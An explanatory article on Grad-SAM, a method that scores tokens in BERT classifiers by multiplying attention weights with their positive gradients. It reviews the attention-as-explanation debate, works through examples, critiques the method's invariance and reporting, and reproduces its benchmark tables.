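# Grad-SAM: explaining transformer predictions with attention maps and their gradients

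## Attention weights and the dispute over what they explain

Gradient Self-Attention Maps, or Grad-SAM, is a method for estimating how much each word of a text contributed to the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-SAM* (2021) at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, can be fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples, until it can sort texts into classes. When the resulting classifier labels a new text, Grad-SAM is meant to identify which words led to that label.

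A transformer's attention weights seem to partly explain its predictions. In 2019 and 2020, researchers argued over whether the weights explain anything, and Grad-SAM is easiest to understand as a response to that argument.

### The vocabulary, on one short sentence

Suppose the classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a review reads "the film is slow but moving". BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the six words here is one token, and a special [CLS] token at the start and a separator token at the end bring the total to eight. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates each vector using information from all eight.

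Attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer, do the mixing. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Each head computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much one token's position draws on another's. The weights a position assigns sum to 1. If the position of "moving" draws on "slow" with a weight of 0.6 in some head, 0.4 remains for the other seven positions, including its own. A six-word review with eight tokens needs 64 weights per head, or 9,216 across all 144 heads.

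After the last layer, the classification step turns only the [CLS] vector into a logit, the model's raw score for a class before conversion into a probability. The gradient of the logit with respect to an internal number, such as one of the 9,216 weights, is the rate at which the logit changes when that number rises slightly.

An attribution method gives each input token a score for its contribution to the prediction, but it is hard to know whether the scores are right. If a method highlights "moving" in a film review, most people will accept the explanation because that word would have persuaded them. But the classifier may have learned that "film" is more common in positive reviews than "movie" and scored the text on that. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. Much of the dispute is about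 which of these two properties is in question.

### The original quarrel, over recurrent networks

For years researchers had presented heat maps of attention weights over a text as explanations of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a state vector at each word. A single attention layer weights these vectors and adds them up. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

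Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of word importance. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradient scores correlated at 0.37 on average on IMDB film reviews, and at about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Scores from deleting words one at a time and recording the change in output also agreed poorly with attention, but they agreed much better with the gradient scores. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that handles each word separately, the IMDB correlation rose to about 0.65. They guessed that this was because a recurrent state at one word already contains information from its neighbours, so a weight on that state does not apply to that word alone.

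"Attention is not Explanation" altered the attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. When the weights were randomly shuffled a hundred times per text, the output often barely changed, even where the original attention was concentrated on a few words. An optimiser then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept a text classifier's output within 0.01, and it frequently found them. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the altered ones on "was", but the prediction was the same. Hospital notes in which a few terms reveal diabetes were an exception, since moving attention off those terms did change the prediction.

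Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. They pointed out that a trained model computes its attention from the text, using parameters it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that computation and picked new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so it is not surprising that many weightings produce the same number. A second explanation can also exist without making the first one false.

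They proposed four tests, again on LSTM classifiers:

- **Uniform weights.** They froze all weights to be equal. On AG News the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was doing almost nothing there, and they dropped both news datasets from the debate. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random restarts.** They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how far attention varies by chance. For the negative diabetes cases it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.
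- **Weights as guides.** They handed the LSTM's weights to a simple network that processes each word without context. On IMDB it scored 0.905 with them, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with uniform ones.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new model to copy the old model's predictions while its attention moved as far away as possible.

The adversary worked, up to a point. An IMDB model matched the original's F1 score with clearly different attention, though across the datasets attention was harder to shift than the text-by-text search had suggested. Adversarial weights also made bad guides: the simple network managed only 0.700 on IMDB with them. (On the anemia notes they did as well as the real ones.)

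This reply narrows the original claim more than it refutes it. The guide test is good evidence that trained attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but it does not show that those words drove this model's output on this text. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversarial models should worry anyone seeking a single faithful explanation, but they thought attention could still provide plausible ones.

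A third group, Serrano and Smith (2019), tested a weaker claim about attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?* and still found it wanting. They ignored the path from words to states and checked only whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to its own layer. They used topic and review-rating classifiers with recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders (which mix in only a word's close neighbours) or no encoder. To test the ranking by erasure, they set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class flipped. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But for the recurrent hierarchical models, neither removal flipped the decision in 84 to 90 percent of test texts.

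"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested rankings of attention weights by removing the weights cumulatively, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should change the class after few removals. Ranking by descending attention beat random order but lost to ranking by the gradient of the model's decision score with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals were at least 1.6 times as numerous as those on which the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of each weight and its gradient often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone. This signed product, computed on a single attention layer, is the direct forerunner of Grad-SAM.

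Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention as explanation. They observed that people who do so mostly want to know which input tokens mattered, and that the implied reader is a developer, who needs faithfulness. Input saliency methods exist for this purpose. One multiplies the gradient at each word's input vector by that vector; another erases the word and records the drop in the score. These methods account for the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle of it. Saliency methods need little extra computation, often one backward pass through the network. Researchers had even been evaluating attention by its agreement with gradients, which suggests using the gradients instead.

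Bastings and Filippova make a strong case against raw attention, but they don't establish saliency as a gold standard. They themselves noted that erasing words may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the input is odd rather than because the erased words were important.

### What changes in a transformer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with one attention layer, or two in the hierarchical case, on top of a recurrent or simpler encoder. Serrano and Smith noted that they had not tested multi-head attention or self-attention, which transformers use. BERT has 144 heads, and its depth and design raise two further objections.

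One concerns what the weights multiply. A head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine the attention weight between them. The value is the content that the head then passes along. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j),$$

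where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output transformation. A large weight on a tiny vector contributes next to nothing. In BERT-base, on 992 passages from Wikipedia, this is what happens with the separator token. Earlier studies had found that it attracts remarkably high weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its vectors are short wherever its weights are high (a rank correlation of −0.69), so its actual contribution is small. BERT handles common words in a similar way: the more frequent the word, the shorter its vector, with almost no matching trend in the attention weights.

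Value vectors have a direction as well as a length. A long value vector may push the [CLS] vector towards "positive" or towards "negative", but attention weights do not indicate which, because they are never below zero. In the example review, "slow" and "moving" might well receive equal weights and push in opposite directions.

The other objection is that deeper layers mix information from different tokens. After one layer, the vector at the position of "moving" also contains information from "slow" and "film", and the next layer combines these already mixed vectors. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words, recorded the change in the prediction, and compared these importance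 scores with the attention that [CLS] gives each position. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and slightly negative in the third and fourth, then partly recovered to 0.29 in the sixth.

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace each position back to the input words, and accounts for the part of each vector that skips the attention step. By the sixth layer, rollout correlated with the importance scores at 0.71. On DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, fine-tuned for sentiment, however, neither raw attention nor rollout correlated with input gradients at more than 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema suggested, among other next steps, adjusting attention weights with gradient-based methods.

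*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much of each position's vector in BERT still comes from its own input token. The median share is 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth. By the last two layers, some other token is the largest contributor at 30 percent of positions. In the same study, a learned linear map could still recover the original token from 93 percent of the final-layer vectors. A final-layer vector therefore mixes in information from other tokens but can usually still be matched to its own.

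Brunner and colleagues also gave the altered-weights argument a mathematical form. Let $A$ be a head's attention matrix and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors, so that the head's output is $AT$. The rank of $T$ cannot exceed the head's dimension, which is 64 in BERT-base. If the text has more tokens than that, some rows of $T$ are linear combinations of others, and there are nonzero matrices $\tilde{A}$ with $\tilde{A}T = 0$. Adding one of them to $A$ changes the attention weights but not the output. The proof still holds if the new weights must be positive and sum to 1, as long as the text has at least two more tokens than the head dimension. It does not apply to an eight-token review, but a review of 179 tokens has infinitely many equivalent weightings in every head. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here as well, because BERT computes one particular set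 of weights and the proof does not show that it could have learned to compute the others.

### Attention and gradients in a one-layer model

Most of the dispute ran on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead worked out on paper how the two kinds of explanation differ, for a model small enough to allow it. The model has one layer of $K$ attention heads. Each head adds up the value vectors $v_t$ of the tokens with the weights $\alpha_t$ that [CLS] gives them, and a linear layer $W_\ell$ turns the sum into a score. The prediction $f$ is the average over heads. Their theorem states the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input vector $e_t$ of token $t$:

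$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{heads}}\left[\alpha_t W_v^{\top} W_\ell^{\top} + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^{\top} q\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the query of [CLS] and $d$ is the dimension of the keys. The expression has two parts because changing a word's input vector changes both its value and its key. The change in value gives $\alpha_t W_v^{\top} W_\ell^{\top}$. The change in key shifts attention towards or away from the word, which matters to the extent that the word's value differs from the weighted average of all the values.

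Both parts contain the factor $\alpha_t$, which Lopardo and colleagues see as part of the reason attention and gradients correlate at all. An attention heat map leaves out the rest of the formula, including $W_\ell$, which determines whether a word counts for or against the class. If $W_\ell v_t$ is zero in a one-head model, the token adds nothing to the score, however large its attention weight.

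In a made-up example, one head's [CLS] token gives "slow" a weight of 0.4 and "moving" 0.3, while $W_\ell v_t$ is −1 for "slow" and +2 for "moving". Attention ranks "slow" first, but "slow" lowers the positive score by 0.4 and "moving" raises it by 0.6. In this model, $W_\ell v_t$ is also the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight, so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives exactly these contributions. This is the best theoretical argument for the kind of product that Serrano and Smith tried and Grad-SAM adopted. The match is exact only because the model has one layer and nothing nonlinear after it. Lopardo and colleagues warn that even the link between attention and gradients may fail in deeper models, and BERT has twelve layers with nonlinear steps in each.

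The theorem did not settle the dispute. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) still describe the value of attention weights for explanation as contested. They build new methods for BERT and image classifiers on Grad-SAM's product of weights and gradients. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares raw attention weights with weights scaled by vector length, following Kobayashi and colleagues, as signals for locating fabricated passages. Success at that task would show that attention carries information about errors, but not that it explains why a model wrote what it did.

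### Where the Grad-SAM authors stand

Barkan and colleagues cite both sides of the dispute without fully taking either. They cite Jain and Wallace for the view that attention sometimes fails to explain predictions faithfully, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, among others, for the view that it can offer meaningful interpretations. They also acknowledge, citing Bastings and Filippova, that gradient methods have been more faithful in some settings. Their method keeps the attention weights and uses gradients to select among them, counting a weight only if raising it would raise the logit.

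Barkan and colleagues summarize the literature loosely in places. They list a paper by Danish Pruthi and colleagues among the defenders of attention, although that paper introduced a way to train models to produce misleading attention weights, which hide words the models rely on. They also credit Abnar and Zuidema, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Serrano and Smith with showing that gradients correlate highly with importance scores from human annotators, but none of the three papers collected such scores. Serrano and Smith did show that gradients rank attended items better than attention weights do. Barkan and colleagues also cite this result, which is the one they need to support Grad-SAM.

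Gradients address the transformer-specific objection about value vectors far better than the one about mixing. The gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies and on everything later layers do with it, so the score reflects both the vector's size and its direction. But the gradient covers only the path from the weight to the output. It doesn't show how earlier layers formed the vector at that position, or how much of "moving" is left in it by layer twelve. Grad-SAM adds up a position's scores over all layers and assigns the total to the word that started there. Brunner and colleagues had already pointed out that this kind of summing in earlier attention studies rested on an assumption nobody had checked, and their own measurements only partly support it.

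## How Grad-SAM scores a token

Grad-SAM works on a fine-tuned classifier and needs no further training. Explaining one prediction takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Barkan and colleagues developed the method for BERT but note that it applies to any model with self-attention layers.

### The calculation

1. Run the text through BERT and keep the attention matrix $A^{lm}$ of every head $m$ in every layer $l$. For a text of $N$ tokens, each matrix has $N$ rows and $N$ columns.
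2. Choose the logit $s$ to explain. In a task with several classes, Barkan and colleagues take the logit of the correct class. In a two-class task their model has a single logit, so they take that.
3. Run one backward pass from $s$ to get $G^{lm} = \partial s/\partial A^{lm}$, a matrix with one gradient for each attention weight.
4. Apply ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, to the gradients. Then multiply each weight by its gradient: $H^{lm} = A^{lm} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}(G^{lm})$, where $\circ$ means entry by entry.
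5. For each token, add up the entries of $H$ that belong to attention paid to that token, over all heads, layers and attending tokens. Divide by $LMN$, the number of layers times heads times tokens.
6. Give [CLS], the separator and any padding tokens (fillers that bring short texts up to a fixed length) a score of minus infinity, which keeps them at the bottom of the ranking.

With $i$ for the attending token and $j$ for the token that receives the score, steps 4 and 5 become

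$$r_j = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l,\,m,\,i} A^{lm}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(G^{lm}_{ij}\big).$$

The divisor is the same for every token in a text, so it does not affect the ranking. A token scores highly if other tokens attend to it strongly and if increasing that attention would raise the logit.

The choice of logit determines which class the scores explain. The correct class's logit can be used on a labelled test set, but when the model misclassifies a text, the scores explain a class it did not predict. New texts have no label, so the natural substitute is the predicted class. A raw logit also ignores the competition between classes. A token that raises all the logits equally leaves every probability unchanged, yet Grad-SAM gives it a positive score. Serrano and Smith avoided this by differentiating the probability of the predicted class.

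Code that implements the published formula must also sum over the correct index. Barkan and colleagues sum over the rows of $H$, and they describe entry $ij$ of $A$ as the attention that token $i$ receives from token $j$. In the usual layout, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf describe in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), row $i$ contains the weights that token $i$ gives to the others, and every row sums to 1. With matrices in that layout, the code must sum columns, as the formula above does. If it summed rows, all-layer attention, the baseline that averages the attention a token receives over all heads and layers, would give every token the same score, and the mistake would be obvious. In Grad-SAM the gradients make the row sums differ, so the code would return a plausible-looking ranking of the wrong quantity.

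Barkan and colleagues use ReLU to set negative gradients to zero before summing, and they stress that the order matters. They observed that BERT has many attention weights close to zero with negative gradients. Suppose that 100 weights of 0.01 on some token each have a gradient of −1, and one weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 2. (These weights can sum to more than 1 because they come from different rows and heads.) Without ReLU, the 100 small products add up to −1 and cancel the large product of 1, so the token scores 0. With ReLU, the small products become 0 and the token scores 1.

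Grad-SAM argues that the single large weight is the information worth keeping and that the small ones obscure it. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish this. If the hundred small weights together lower the logit by 1, the token's net contribution is zero, and zero is a fair score. The case for ReLU therefore rests on the ablation scores, where it makes a large difference.

### A worked example

Take the two-word review "not great" and an invented model with two layers of one head each. To keep the matrices small, leave out the separator, so that the tokens are [CLS], "not" and "great", in that order. The model predicts "negative", and $s$ is the logit of the negative class. In layer 1,

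$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}.2&.5&.3\\.1&.3&.6\\.3&.3&.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1\\-.5&2&-.5\\.1&-.2&.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and in layer 2,

$$A^2=\begin{pmatrix}.2&.3&.5\\.3&.4&.3\\.3&.3&.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last two rows of $G^2$ are zero because the classifier takes only the [CLS] vector as input, so the last-layer attention from the other two positions can't affect the output.

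Multiplying the weights by the positive gradients gives

$$H^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&.5&0\\0&.6&0\\.03&0&.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&.3&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column for "not" adds up to 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.4, and the column for "great" to 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. Dividing by $LMN = 2 \times 1 \times 3 = 6$ gives final scores of 0.23 and 0.20.

All-layer attention ranks the words in the opposite order, giving "not" 2.1 and "great" 2.5 before the division. Much of the total for "great" comes from the attention weight of 0.6 from "not" to "great" in layer 1. The gradient there is negative, so this attention works against the prediction. Each word's total also includes 0.7 from the two rows of layer 2 that cannot influence the output.

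Now suppose the model has a single logit, as in Barkan and colleagues' two-class tasks, and a high value means "positive". If this logit is the negative of $s$, every gradient changes sign and ReLU keeps the entries it discarded before. The score for "not" drops to 0.06, and "great" scores 0.6. These scores are correct as a measure of the evidence for the positive class, but misleading as an explanation of why the model predicted "negative".

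Flipping the sign of the logit for negative predictions would fix this, but Barkan and colleagues do not mention doing so. Their published examples still look right. For one sentence that BERT classified as negative, the top tokens are "flashy", "pretentious" and "impenetrable". Perhaps the code flipped the sign or the model had two logits after all, but the description in the paper is not detailed enough to tell.

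### What the gradient adds

Barkan and colleagues use $G$ without working out what it consists of. The derivation is short. In any one head, the output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of value vectors $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Let $g_i = \partial s/\partial o_i$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to that output. The weight $A_{ij}$ can reach the logit only through $o_i$, and $o_i$ changes by $v_j$ for each unit of $A_{ij}$, so

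$$G_{ij} = g_i \cdot v_j.$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same identity for the training loss of a single attention head. Since attention weights are never negative, it follows that

$$H_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; g_i \cdot (A_{ij} v_j)\big).$$

The vector $A_{ij} v_j$ is what token $j$ adds to position $i$ in this head. An entry of $H$ measures how far that addition moves the output in a direction that raises the logit, so the score depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. A separator token with a large attention weight and a short value vector, the pattern that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT, tends to get a small entry. A word whose value vector points in a direction that lowers the logit gets zero, even if the vector is long.

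A word's query and key also influence the prediction by helping to set the attention weights. $G$ doesn't account for how the weights in its own layer were computed, so the score omits this influence within that layer.

There is a further difficulty in reading $G_{ij}$ as the effect of paying more attention. The gradient describes a change in one weight while all the others stay fixed, and BERT cannot make such a change. Its weights come out of softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into weights that sum to 1, so extra attention to one token has to come from the rest. Agarwal and colleagues also derive the gradient with respect to a raw score. Written for the logit, with $e_{ij}$ for the raw score behind $A_{ij}$, their result is

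$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(G_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik} G_{ik}\Big).$$

Raising a token's raw score increases the logit only if the token's gradient is above the weighted average of its row. In layer 2 of the example, the average for the [CLS] row is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3. The gradient for "not" is 1, which is below average, so the logit would fall if a higher raw score shifted the attention of [CLS] towards "not". Grad-SAM nevertheless adds 0.3 to the score of "not" for this entry.

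### Identical models with different scores

The same property of the weights leads to a weakness that Barkan and colleagues do not discuss. Add a constant vector $c$ to every value vector in a head. Because each row of weights sums to 1, the new output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(v_j + c) = o_i + c,$$

whatever the text and whatever the weights. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, use this step to show that a value bias, a constant vector that the model adds to all its values, passes through attention unaltered. After attention, the model multiplies the head's output by a matrix $W_O$ and adds another bias $b$. Replacing $b$ with $b - W_O c$ cancels the shift exactly. BERT has both biases, as the layer equations in *BitFit* by Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) confirm, so the change is possible in BERT itself.

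The altered model gives the same output as the original on every possible text. Its attention weights are the same too, and so is each $g_i$. But the gradients with respect to the weights become

$$G'_{ij} = g_i \cdot (v_j + c) = G_{ij} + g_i \cdot c.$$

All the gradients in a row shift by the same amount, which can change which ones ReLU sets to zero. In layer 2 of the example, a $c$ with $g_i \cdot c = 2$ for the [CLS] row changes that row's gradients from (0, 1, 2) to (2, 3, 4). "Not" now scores 1.1 from layer 1 and 0.9 from layer 2, or 2.0 in total, while "great" scores 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2. The ranking has reversed, although the model still computes the same function. With a shift of −2, ReLU would set all the layer 2 gradients in the row to zero, leaving "not" at 1.1 and "great" at 0.2.

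Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated a closely related problem in image classifiers. They added a constant to input images of handwritten digits and cancelled it in the bias of the first layer. This changed the heat maps of the gradient multiplied by the input, but not those of the plain gradient. By choosing the constant, they made a checkerboard pattern appear in the explanation of a digit.

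Grad-SAM violates implementation invariance here. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes this as the requirement that attributions depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, not on how a particular network's parameters express it. Some people will find this too strict for a method meant to examine a model's internals, since attention weights themselves can differ between networks that compute the same function. This example is harder to excuse, though, because the two versions have identical attention weights and differ only in two bias terms. Their training loss is also identical, so it gives no reason to prefer one version.

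Experiments would be needed to find out how much this distorts the rankings of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. Subtracting each row's weighted average from its gradients before applying ReLU would remove the ambiguity, because the shift changes the gradients and their average equally. In the example, this correction gives "not" about 0.93 and "great" 0.48, with or without the shift. It is equivalent to scoring tokens by the positive part of the raw-score gradient. The correction makes the scores well defined, but it might not make them better at picking out the important words.

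### Grad-CAM and its late ReLU

Barkan and colleagues present their method partly by contrast with an earlier one for images. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explain the predictions of convolutional networks, which build up a stack of feature maps, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps $F^k$ of the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in each map, which gives one number $\alpha_k$ per map. The heat map is then

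$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM was designed for images rather than text, and its calculation differs from Grad-SAM's in three other ways. It uses one layer instead of all of them. It averages the gradients within a map instead of keeping a separate gradient for every weight. It also applies ReLU after the sum, when positive and negative contributions have already cancelled, whereas Grad-SAM applies it before. Averaging would be particularly harmful for attention, because a single gradient per head could scale the whole head but would leave the ranking within it the same as that of the attention weights.

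Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues (2021) give much of the reasoning behind these choices in *GAM*, a companion paper on images by largely the same team. They apply ReLU to the activations and their gradients, multiply each activation by its own gradient, and combine several layers. They argue that Grad-CAM can black out an important region. Several feature maps may support the class at a pixel while others respond weakly there and have negative averaged gradients. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the ReLU applied after the sum sets the pixel to zero, and less relevant pixels stand out instead. The same problem occurs in the earlier example with a hundred small weights.

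GAM also rescales each layer's map to a common range before averaging. Grad-SAM does not, so a layer with larger gradients affects the final ranking more. Grad-SAM also does not need the second ReLU, on the activations, because attention weights are never negative.

Selvaraju and colleagues also reverse the sign of the gradient to highlight regions that count against a class. Removing their contents would make the network more confident in that class. The single-logit mistake described above produces this kind of map by accident.

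### Tracing relevance through the layers

The closest relative of Grad-SAM came out at almost the same time. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, presented it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2021. It covers models that combine images with text as well as plain self-attention. For each layer they compute

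$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \circ A)^+,$$

where $\nabla A$ is the gradient that Grad-SAM calls $G$ and the plus sign means that negative entries become zero. Because $A$ is never negative, the sign of each product is the sign of its gradient, and $(\nabla A \circ A)^+$ equals $H$ exactly. The two methods start from the same numbers.

They part ways over what to do with the layers. Grad-SAM adds them up. Chefer and colleagues keep a relevance matrix $R$, whose rows describe how much each position owes to each input token. It starts as the identity matrix, since before the first layer each position contains only its own token. Every layer then updates it by

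$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R,$$

and the [CLS] row of the final matrix supplies the scores. The extra $R$ on the right accounts for mixing in earlier layers. If [CLS] draws on the position of "great" in layer 2, the credit goes to whatever words had fed into that position by then, not automatically to "great". Grad-SAM has no equivalent step.

In the worked example, $R$ after layer 1 is the identity plus $H^1$. After layer 2, the [CLS] row gives

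- "not": 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.98
- "great": 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.2

so "great" comes out ahead and the order of Grad-SAM's ranking reverses. The difference comes from the entry of 0.6 for the attention that "not" pays to itself in layer 1. Grad-SAM counts it in full. Chefer and colleagues' rule multiplies it by 0.3, the relevance of that position to [CLS] in layer 2, which leaves 0.18.

Tracing is the more principled way to assign credit to words, but this rule partly double-counts how much layer 2 draws on each position. The gradient in layer 1 already includes that in its measure of the effect on the final logit, and the rule then multiplies by the relevance from layer 2. The rule also starts from the same products as Grad-SAM, so a shift in the value bias can change its scores too.

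An earlier version, which Chefer and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2021, carries relevance through the layers in a similar way but multiplies the gradients by scores from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the raw attention weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class to be explained and passes relevance back through the network, using rules designed to keep the total constant. It requires special code for every type of layer, while the ICCV version, like Grad-SAM, needs only the attention matrices and their gradients.

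Barkan and colleagues cite neither paper. They also do not cite *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), in which Hao, Dong and colleagues had already attributed BERT's predictions to its attention connections. Hao, Dong and colleagues used the results to find heads that could be removed with little loss and to draw trees of the interactions between words. None of these methods is a baseline in the Grad-SAM experiments.

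## What the original experiments showed

Barkan and colleagues tested Grad-SAM by masking words and checking how well BERT-base could still classify the texts. They say they used five tasks but list only four, and they fine-tuned a separate model for each. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has single sentences from film reviews and IMDB has whole reviews, and both are labelled positive or negative. AG News has articles about world affairs, sports, business or science. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model receives a passage, a question and a possible answer, and decides whether the answer is true.

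They compared seven ways of ranking the tokens of a text. Apart from Grad-SAM itself, four are versions of it with something left out:

- all-layer attention, which has no gradients
- the signed gradient, which has neither attention weights nor ReLU
- the positive gradient, which has ReLU but no attention weights
- the signed product, which multiplies weights by gradients without ReLU

The other two come from FRESH, a system that Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. The input gradient method scores words by the gradients with respect to their input vectors. [CLS] attention uses the attention weights from [CLS] to the other tokens in the second-to-last layer.

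### Keeping the top words, then removing them

In the keep-only test, Barkan and colleagues kept the top 20 percent of tokens (30 percent for IMDB), masked the rest and measured macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) reports an average length of 36 words for AG News articles and 18 for SST sentences, so on SST the model often had to classify a sentence about a film from three or four words.

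| Macro F1, top tokens only | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no masking | .904 | .942 | .957 | .682 |
| Input gradient (FRESH) | .682 | .863 | .933 | .654 |
| [CLS] attention (FRESH) | .812 | .911 | .941 | .639 |
| All-layer attention | .801 | .855 | .837 | .632 |
| Signed gradient | .706 | .792 | .715 | .634 |
| Positive gradient | .819 | .911 | .946 | .657 |
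| Signed product | .810 | .778 | .743 | .636 |
| Grad-SAM | .823 | .921 | .949 | .662 |

In the removal test, Barkan and colleagues masked the top 20 percent of tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell, so a higher score is better. A score of .195 means accuracy fell by 19.5 percentage points.

| Fall in accuracy, top tokens masked | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (FRESH) | .160 | .101 | .050 | .090 |
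| [CLS] attention (FRESH) | .165 | .177 | .055 | .082 |
| All-layer attention | .113 | .118 | .047 | .093 |
| Signed gradient | .072 | .109 | .031 | .113 |
| Positive gradient | .179 | .132 | .059 | .120 |
| Signed product | .152 | .120 | .052 | .103 |
| Grad-SAM | .195 | .140 | .065 | .122 |

Barkan and colleagues call this second measure AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, and cite Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*. Nguyen's version is different. It removes the top word, then the top two, and so on up to $K = 10$, and averages the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

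$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..k})\big)\Big\rangle.$$

Here $f(x)$ is that probability for the full text, $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ is the text without its $k$ top words, and the angle brackets mean an average over texts. Nguyen's AOPC scores are not comparable with those of Barkan and colleagues, who report only one cut, at 20 percent, and so have no curve to take an area over. Their score is the same whether a method ranks the decisive word first or fourth, as long as the word falls within the cut. It counts only changed predictions, whereas Nguyen's also reflects a loss of confidence.

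### Where the gain comes from

Grad-SAM has the best score in seven of the eight columns. The exception is AG News in the removal test, where masking the words ranked highest by [CLS] attention lowers accuracy by 17.7 points and masking those ranked highest by Grad-SAM lowers it by 14.0. This 3.7-point gap is larger than Grad-SAM's leads over the runner-up in the test's other three columns, which are 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2 points. Barkan and colleagues nevertheless write that Grad-SAM outperforms the other methods in this test.

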